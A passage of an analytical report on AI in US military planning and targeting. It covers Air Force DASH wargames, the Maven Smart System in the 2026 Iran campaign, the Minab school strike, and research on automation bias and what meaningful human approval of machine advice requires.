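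Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The headline of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls them hallucinations, but choosing the wrong sensor is an oversight, unlike the control measures that AI invented at Fort Polk. Claude attributed the errors to the short time available for programming and expected later versions to make fewer.

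Officials and reporters also gave very different figures for how much faster AI was in this experiment. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came 16 times faster. Claude's times of 16 minutes versus eight seconds imply a factor of 120. Breaking Defense compared the number of options produced per minute and got a factor of 400.

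None of these figures necessarily includes the time a person needs to check the options. In simple terms:

time to a decision = time to generate options + (options checked × time per check)

If each check takes two minutes, the human staff need 22 minutes for their three options, 16 to generate them and six to check them. The machine's ten options take eight seconds to generate and 20 minutes to check, so using it saves less than two minutes. If officers check only the machine's top three, they finish in about six minutes, but they then depend on its ranking. The published results do not include how often its top-ranked option was valid, which would be the most useful figure.

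More options can still help if they include some that officers would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to use other services' systems fully. The software could help him most with those systems, but he was also least able to check its suggestions about them, like the artillery officer doing supply work. Another participant, Captain Steven Mohan, said the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

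### The strongest result for AI

The third round, in September 2025, produced the best evidence that software can improve the quality of options as well as their number. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned operations such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48 per cent were "viable and tactically valid". Machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

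Ohlund listed several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of new material to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the best software retained all of it.

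The result is still relevant despite these conditions, because officers in a real war will also be tired, rushed and facing unfamiliar problems. A tool that stores the range of every missile could be valuable to them. But a staff that had trained together on these problems might do much better than 48 per cent.

The company behind the best tool had also reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time of less than a minute to generate options does not include this preparation. In a war, someone would have to keep the data in order as units moved, ran out of missiles or lost radars. Operators also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include them.

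The comparison also favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, or said who judged the options and how, or how often officers chose a valid option with the software's help. This last omission is serious because officers who produce valid options less than half the time may also struggle to recognise bad ones from a machine. In Henley's account, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

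Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

### Trials in 2026

Since then, the Air Force has tested several of the tools together in a two-week trial of services from earlier rounds, described by Edwards (2026) in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*. Testing them together is useful because one tool's mistake can become the next tool's input. If three tools in a chain are each right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects their errors, the final result is right only about 73 per cent of the time. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines.

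In another DASH round, which the Air Force announced in September, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that software tracked the crew's work with and without the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part, said that a well-designed human-machine team can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". The Fort Polk captains made a similar claim. The Air Force may have the data to test it, but the announcement included no times, error rates or workload scores.

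The Army took a newer version of COA-GPT to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes it as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, which should help with plans that are hard to put into words. The Army described the system's purpose but gave no results. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that marines and others would play against an AI-controlled enemy, which will test AI more as an opponent than as an adviser.

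### Faster drafts or better decisions?

The table compares the trials that reported results.

| Trial | Comparison | Speed or volume | Evidence of quality | Use of the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Polk brigade | None | Three orders in about 23 hours each | Staff found errors in AI output and corrected them | Understanding the problem and weighing risk, according to participants |
| Mission analysis at the staff college | 14 students without AI agents, 2 with them | About 5 hours against 2 | 60% "equivalence"; scorers not described | Not measured |
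| Wargame at the staff college | Usual pace with dice | Nine turns a day instead of about two | Organisers' impressions | More turns |
| Marine Corps exercises | None | Not timed | Students' own ratings | Not measured |
| Scale AI's claim | Unspecified control groups | Mission analysis 36% faster | "Equal to or higher"; method not given | Not reported |
| War College Pacific game | None reported | Half an hour of play with a flawed plan | Players found the flaw themselves | None saved |
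| DASH 1 | Earlier run without the software | Decision time cut to about a seventh | Errors on par with humans | Not reported |
| DASH 2 | Human-only teams | Ten options in 8 seconds against three in 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par"; some options not viable | More options |
| DASH 3 | Human planners | Less than a minute against about 19 | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for humans | Not reported |

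There is strong evidence that AI speeds up drafting. It comes from different tools, services and tasks, and some of the differences in speed are too large to be easily explained by practice or a weak comparison. The evidence on quality is mostly about documents and options, which a commander still has to turn into a decision. An option is valid if the force can carry it out. In the bridge example, the night crossing and the drive up the road could both be valid, so the software could score 100 per cent for validity without helping the commander choose between them.

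The claim that AI gives commanders time to think is plausible but largely untested. At Fort Polk, the staff could have recorded how long the commander spent at the map, how many assumptions they challenged and whether the plan changed as a result. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether they spent the saved hours on judgement, on correcting the AI's drafts or on adding detail, which Pitts saw other staffs do.

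Ohlund wants future DASH experiments to include ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". These would be closer to a commander's real work, but assessors would need experienced officers to rate the answers blind instead of measuring the percentage of valid options.

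## How has AI sped up targeting?

AI targeting has moved from trials to combat. US forces used the Maven Smart System throughout their 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026, and it let them draw up target lists much faster. It is less clear how well anyone checked those targets, and on the campaign's first day a strike hit a school and killed more than a hundred children.

### From drone video to a targeting system

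The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, which had more cameras than people to monitor them. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the software from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

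Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The name Maven still covers the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. Officers view and act on the models' results through a platform called the Maven Smart System.

Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the increase to the Iran war, but Palantir says the number had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, so these figures don't show that the war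 sped up the growth.

In March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanently funded programme by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Every combatant command already used the system when he gave the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

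### One gun battery, step by step

Suppose the brigade at the bridge uses Maven to look for enemy guns within range of the river. The work follows the kill chain, from finding a target to assessing the strike:

1. The software brings data from many sources onto one map, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
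2. Computer-vision models search the images and mark anything that resembles a gun.
3. An analyst looks at the image and confirms or rejects the label.
4. The software proposes aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit the target and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer with the authority to do so orders the strike on the same screen.
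6. Drones or satellites film the result. The software can also go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Much of the time saved comes from having all this in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

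The ranking in step 4, like that in a course-of-action generator, depends on criteria someone has chosen. If time matters most, a howitzer that can fire in three minutes will rank above a jet that needs twelve. But if the target battery is beside an apartment block, the jet's smaller bomb may be the better choice. Maven can show where civilians live, but an officer still has to weigh the risk to them against a nine-minute delay.

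An analyst who confirms a label in step 3 agrees only that the object is a gun, a truck or a building. Whether US forces may attack it depends on who is using it and what for, which an image often can't show.

During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. By Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as hostile.

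### What language models add

Language models let users search all this data by asking questions in ordinary words. An officer can ask for every radar site within fifty miles, ranked by importance. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said such models could also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. At the river, a model might detect that the same three trucks visit a wood every evening before the guns fire.

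CSIS describes several such tools, based on Palantir's documents. One answers questions about files that users upload, and another provides assistants loaded with an organisation's own information. A third helps with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process. It could save the brigade a lot of time if the guns are in an allied unit's sector and the allies are not yet cleared to see the pictures.

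An unnamed intelligence official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. The official gives no method for either figure. The figures may well describe particular tasks, since making the whole process fifty times faster would also require much faster missile flight and legal review.

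### Twenty people at Scarlet Dragon

An assessment quoted by CSIS found that, in the 2023–24 Scarlet Dragon exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

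This measures labour, and it suggests that one person with Maven can do the work that once took a hundred, at least for the part of targeting that the exercises covered. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the corps' gains were in the "fires" process, which covers attacks with weapons such as artillery and rockets. CSET says similar tools could still bring such gains in ammunition supply and the planning of daily air sorties.

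The comparison does not show that the 20 people chose targets as accurately as the 2,000 did. CSIS does not say how the assessment defined performance. An exercise has no real civilians, and its enemy may be easier to find than a real one. Some of the gain must come from twenty years of improvements in drones and communications. The count of 20 may also leave out people elsewhere who label images, maintain the software and update the databases, though the 2003 cell had outside help too.

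Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before this technology his people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. If the 2003 cell divided its time that way, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 could do only a third as much, even if software did all the gathering. In that case, either software now does some of the analysis or people do less of it for each target.

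Cukor was speaking loosely, so this is only a rough check. But it gives a reason to question CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The Scarlet Dragon figures cannot support that claim without a count of mistakes. Commanders could also use some of the gain to spend longer on each target. A cell of 200 with Maven would still be a tenth the size of the old one, and it could spend ten times as long on each target as the cell of 20.

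### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The air war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

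Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a briefing that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". Stanley said that forces had "leveraged" Maven to conduct the strikes. Both statements are plausible, but the number of strikes does not show what AI contributed. It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has, how weak the enemy's defences are and how many targets planners had already prepared.

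Observers disagree widely about how unusual the first day was. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the tempo as unachievable by humans alone. Cooper, however, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. If his comparison is even roughly right, a force without Maven managed about half as much 23 years earlier, so the tenfold figure must refer to something narrower than the scale of the attack.

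Preparation probably accounts for much of the first day's total. The White House count includes 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry. Factories do not move, so planners can identify them years ahead. CSET describes a decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning each day's air sorties, so the first attacks would have been planned well before the war. The slower pace of the next few days also fits a long list of targets prepared in advance, though tired crews and a dwindling number of obvious targets could also have slowed the campaign.

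Reports also differ on how much of the work a language model did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in an August commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's model, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS says only that Maven, with Claude as its language model, helped to strike them. Cooper spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and named none. "Generate" could mean that a model found a new target in fresh images, or that it pulled an old entry out of a database and moved it up a list. Finding a new target needs far more evidence behind it than moving up an old one.

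The Pentagon has since started to replace Claude after a dispute over the model's terms of use. SpaceX (which makes the Grok models), OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their technology for classified networks. CSIS found it unclear which of their models would run in Maven, so any claim that Grok or another model was used in a particular strike would need separate evidence.

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use of Maven rose steeply during the war. Unclassified use rose by 38 per cent month on month, and classified use by 89 per cent. Peak daily use of language models rose by 4,425 per cent, and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text a model takes in and produces).

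Even if US forces had struck 1,000 targets on that day, the day's tokens would come to 20 million per target, as much text as in well over a hundred books. Most of them probably went on other work, such as summarising reports or running software agents. By no means all Maven users were working on Iran. Token counts also rise each time an agent rereads the same document. The counts show how heavily people used the models, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the models produced in the war.

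Finding targets faster may also shift the delay elsewhere. Stanley asked in September whether US supply chains could sustain a war on this scale for months or years, and Mazol called secure computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

### How long does each target get?

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That does not mean that each got only 86 seconds of attention, because many people can work at once. A simple formula gives the average:

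minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours. Together they have 14,400 person-minutes a day.

| Targets in a day | One every | Person-minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 42 |
| 1,000 (first 24 hours) | 86 seconds | 14 |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 3 |

The last row's figure for how many targets the programme can now handle in a day comes from Manson's book, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry. All the review times are illustrative. Central Command's real staffing is not public, so the table uses 20, the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell.

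Everyone involved shares the fourteen minutes. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander split the time equally, each has three and a half minutes. That may be enough for an isolated radar station in the desert, but not for a building in a town, where somebody has to find out who else uses it.

Reviewing targets before a war can leave much more time for the rest once it starts. Suppose staff had thoroughly reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets in the weeks before the war. If reviewers spend three minutes confirming that nothing has changed at each one, they use 2,400 person-minutes and have an hour for each of the other 200. This works only if the first review was right and the three-minute check includes a recent picture of the target.

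### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, a figure The National described in March as unverified. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 dead.

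The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some of its staff knew within hours that the strike was American.

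The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

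The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The images may have been older than reported, or someone may have looked at them without recognising a school. A published investigation would need to establish which happened, because newer images would solve the problem of outdated images but might not prevent a failure to recognise a school.

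Accounts of AI's role in the error have changed. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and they blamed human error instead. In September, officials with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI had contributed. They also cited old intelligence, a deadline shortened by the order for an overwhelming first strike, and the lack of any review by civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut sharply.

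Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts. The officials described the problem mainly as misplaced trust in Maven. Some Central Command personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials could not say why. Staff had entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

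Nothing in these accounts suggests that a computer-vision model mistook children for soldiers or that Maven launched a strike by itself. Bloomberg's sources do not say whether an algorithm or a person put the school on the first day's list. Officials close to the investigation blame over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Because the sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the evidence, nobody outside the investigation can judge how much that over-reliance mattered.

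A slower process might have made the same mistake, because it would have started from the same wrong record, which had survived for years in a database that people maintained. But an analyst who spent an hour examining the site would have had more chance to look at a commercial satellite image or ask why a naval base had a playground. The investigators could test this by giving the same file to experienced targeting staff, some for a few minutes and others for an hour, and counting how many in each group noticed the error.

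UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion, which did not depend on the role AI had played. In September they found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. They said the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it.

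The Pentagon had still not released its own report by mid-October, though officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Top officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing.

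### Two checks, or one that nobody made?

Stanley argues that people and machines should catch each other's mistakes. He said in May that "humans alone make mistakes" and that machines alone do too. In his plan, software processes data quickly and a person adds context, professional skill and legal intent. He expects this combination to reduce errors drastically.

The arithmetic supports him if the two checks are independent. In a list of 1,000 targets with 20 mistakes, a human reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the mistakes would leave four. If software then caught 80 per cent of those, less than one would remain on average. Even if the reviewer relaxed and caught only half the mistakes, the software would leave about two, fewer than the careful reviewer alone.

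If the reviewer relaxes in the false belief that software is also checking for mistakes, ten mistakes remain, more than twice as many as before anyone installed the software. This resembles what Bloomberg's sources described at Central Command. Human and software checks can also fail together when both depend on the same database, because an outdated record will often mislead both.

Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This could make Stanley's second check real. To find out, testers could add to a practice list some sites known to have changed use, and count how many the software finds. They would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who gets 300 warnings a day will soon stop investigating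 them.

Evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm is so far lacking. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017, and that he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven did not necessarily cause the rise, which could also have come from more strikes, different targets or looser rules. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the models aided, so critics and supporters cannot compare strikes with and without them.

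### Agents that look for targets

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to find important developments and offer commanders a response. In Maven's basic workflow, a user picks a detected target and asks for options. The department says the new agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds". It also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

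The chief digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk reports that its uses will include "predictive targeting" under human supervision. The phrase could mean predicting where a missile launcher will go next or whether a site will become a threat. The second prediction would be much harder to check, because no image can yet show whether it is right.

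A tool that searches all the time can also raise more false alarms than real ones, because real targets are rare. Suppose agents look at 100,000 vehicles a day, of which 20 are missile launchers. They find 19 of the launchers and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other vehicles. That makes about 100 false alarms, so only about 16 per cent of the alerts are real. A commander who gets a strike option seconds after each alert would need someone to reject about five in six of those options.

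Seconds would matter if a launcher were about to fire, but a commander can usually wait while someone finds out what a building is now used for. The department's promise that agents will not select targets would still allow them to decide which few of thousands of possibilities a commander sees. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

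There are no public results by which to judge Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting" projects that the Pentagon chose to show what rapid AI adoption could achieve. The first demonstrations were due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

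## Does a person who approves a machine's advice still decide?

A person who approves a machine's advice still makes the decision if they could have reached a different answer and acted on it. Formal authority is not enough, because an officer who clicks "approve" is responsible for the strike but may have had no realistic way to discover that the advice was wrong. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79 per cent of Americans said a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. An officer could formally meet that demand whether they spent a day reviewing the advice or two seconds.

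### What approval has to include

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a hearing on military AI held by the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Military Times reported. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a mistake and step in before it did harm.

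The political theorist Elke Schwarz sets a similar but longer test, which Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes. The user needs adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The system has to be predictable and well tested, the user needs training, and there has to be a chance to intervene in time. For the officer who approves a recommendation, these demands come down to four conditions:

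- time to examine the advice as well as read it;
- independent information, which means evidence from outside the sensor, database or model that produced the advice;
- the competence to doubt, which takes knowledge of the subject and of how the software tends to fail;
- real freedom to refuse, without having to justify a "no" far more thoroughly than a "yes".

An approval needs all four. For example, an expert who has a whole day to review the advice, but only the software's own map to check it against, can confirm little more than that the advice is consistent with itself.

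The record of approvals cannot show whether an officer met these conditions. Suppose 98 of 100 recommendations were sound and an officer accepted 98. The officer may have refused the two bad ones, or refused two good ones and accepted both bad ones.

### A warehouse and a rocket launcher

In one hypothetical case, software recommends striking a warehouse that a database lists as an ammunition store, and the brigade's staff has three days to review it. In another, a rocket launcher drives out of a barn near the river, and an officer has one minute to approve a strike.

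| Condition | Warehouse, three days | Launcher, one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to reopen the file and ask for more evidence | Enough for one or two questions |
| Independent information | A new satellite image, a commercial map, a call to local allies | Perhaps a second sensor, but often only the video the software has already analysed |
| Competence to doubt | An imagery analyst, a weapons specialist and a lawyer can each check a part | One officer has to know what a launcher looks like from above, and what the software mistakes for one |
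| Freedom to refuse | The commander can usually postpone the strike at little cost | Refusing may let the launcher fire on soldiers at the river |

In the warehouse case, three days help only if somebody uses them to get new evidence, so the case may be harder than it looks. The record behind the Minab school strike had been wrong for years, which gave people plenty of time to correct it.

The launcher is a harder case, but a minute can be enough to ask one useful question. Suppose 80 per cent of such alerts are correct, and a separate radar detects a launcher in 90 per cent of correct alerts and 20 per cent of false ones. The officer asks whether the radar has detected this launcher. If it has, the chance that the target is real rises to about 95 per cent. If it has not, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and most officers would hold fire. The officer might learn almost nothing by spending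 the full minute watching the same video.

The commission opened its hearing with an even quicker decision. In Kirkuk in 2004, the Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only seconds, but he had his own evidence, experience and the authority to hold fire. The case shows that a quick decision can still involve judgement, although one good outcome does not establish how often soldiers get such decisions right.

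The officer with one minute also relies on criteria the commander approved beforehand, so the quality of the strike depends partly on those criteria. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the commission that when commanders set an acceptable level of civilian harm, the machine works within a framework that people defined. Mysyshyn added that if the rules treat certain demographic traits as proof that someone is a lawful target, AI will not correct those rules.

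### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the best-studied way that judgement weakens. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft.

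In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it most.

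The 25 per cent includes people who took good advice and people who took bad advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice answers right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help. Many participants therefore knew too little to question the advice, whatever they thought of AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

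Those figures probably overstate people's resistance, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two.

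Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They took it in 2025, three years after the public did. They also got 77 per cent of the practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets were students taking a survey at a computer, which typically took 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how a tired officer would decide several days into a battle.

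The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Neither experiment measured errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These omissions may matter more in targeting, where some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag old intelligence.

### One kind of weapon, two habits of trust

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar functions. Both can track and classify aircraft and missiles, and fire either on a person's order or automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compares how the two services ran them.

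The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster, and critics said the Army's training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews more reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, Patriot was in a mode that left the decision to fire to a person, and an operator approved firing at a misidentified target. A researcher quoted in the CSET paper wrote that such a system, with a poorly trained crew, is "de facto a fully automated system".

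The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify aircraft on its Aegis system, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. But in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

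The comparison supports the view that an organisation's habits affect how much people question a machine. It cannot establish which habits are safer, because it starts from famous accidents and does not count how often each system worked. Its evidence about the Navy also includes a 1991 training manual that warns sailors not to rely on the equipment for telling friend from foe, but the manual cannot show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier.

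Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concludes that the danger of military AI lies mainly in how people use and over-rely on it, and less in the technology's autonomy. The Patriot incidents fit this conclusion.

### Do serving officers trust AI?

Senior US officers do not trust AI blindly, at least when surveyed. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled military technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

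Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted systems more when people and software shared control (0.68) than when the system was fully autonomous (0.59) or under purely manual control. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of his research, also reported that service members question the merits of working in teams with machines.

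The respondents were serving officers, so the survey usefully complements the aircraft experiments. But they rated descriptions and had no recommendation to accept or refuse. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. Approving a technology differs from approving a target, but in either case an officer who approves despite doubts provides little protection.

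The precision that officers prefer can make them less likely to catch errors, because users who almost never see a mistake stop looking for one. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point researchers cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Suppose one tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a wary officer catches 60 of them, leaving 40. A better tool makes only ten mistakes in 1,000, and a trusting officer catches one, leaving nine. The better tool is safer, even though the officer's approval contributes almost nothing. A headquarters can therefore have fewer accidents while its people decide less. A low error rate is an excellent reason to use a tool, but it does not show that a person is exercising judgement over it.

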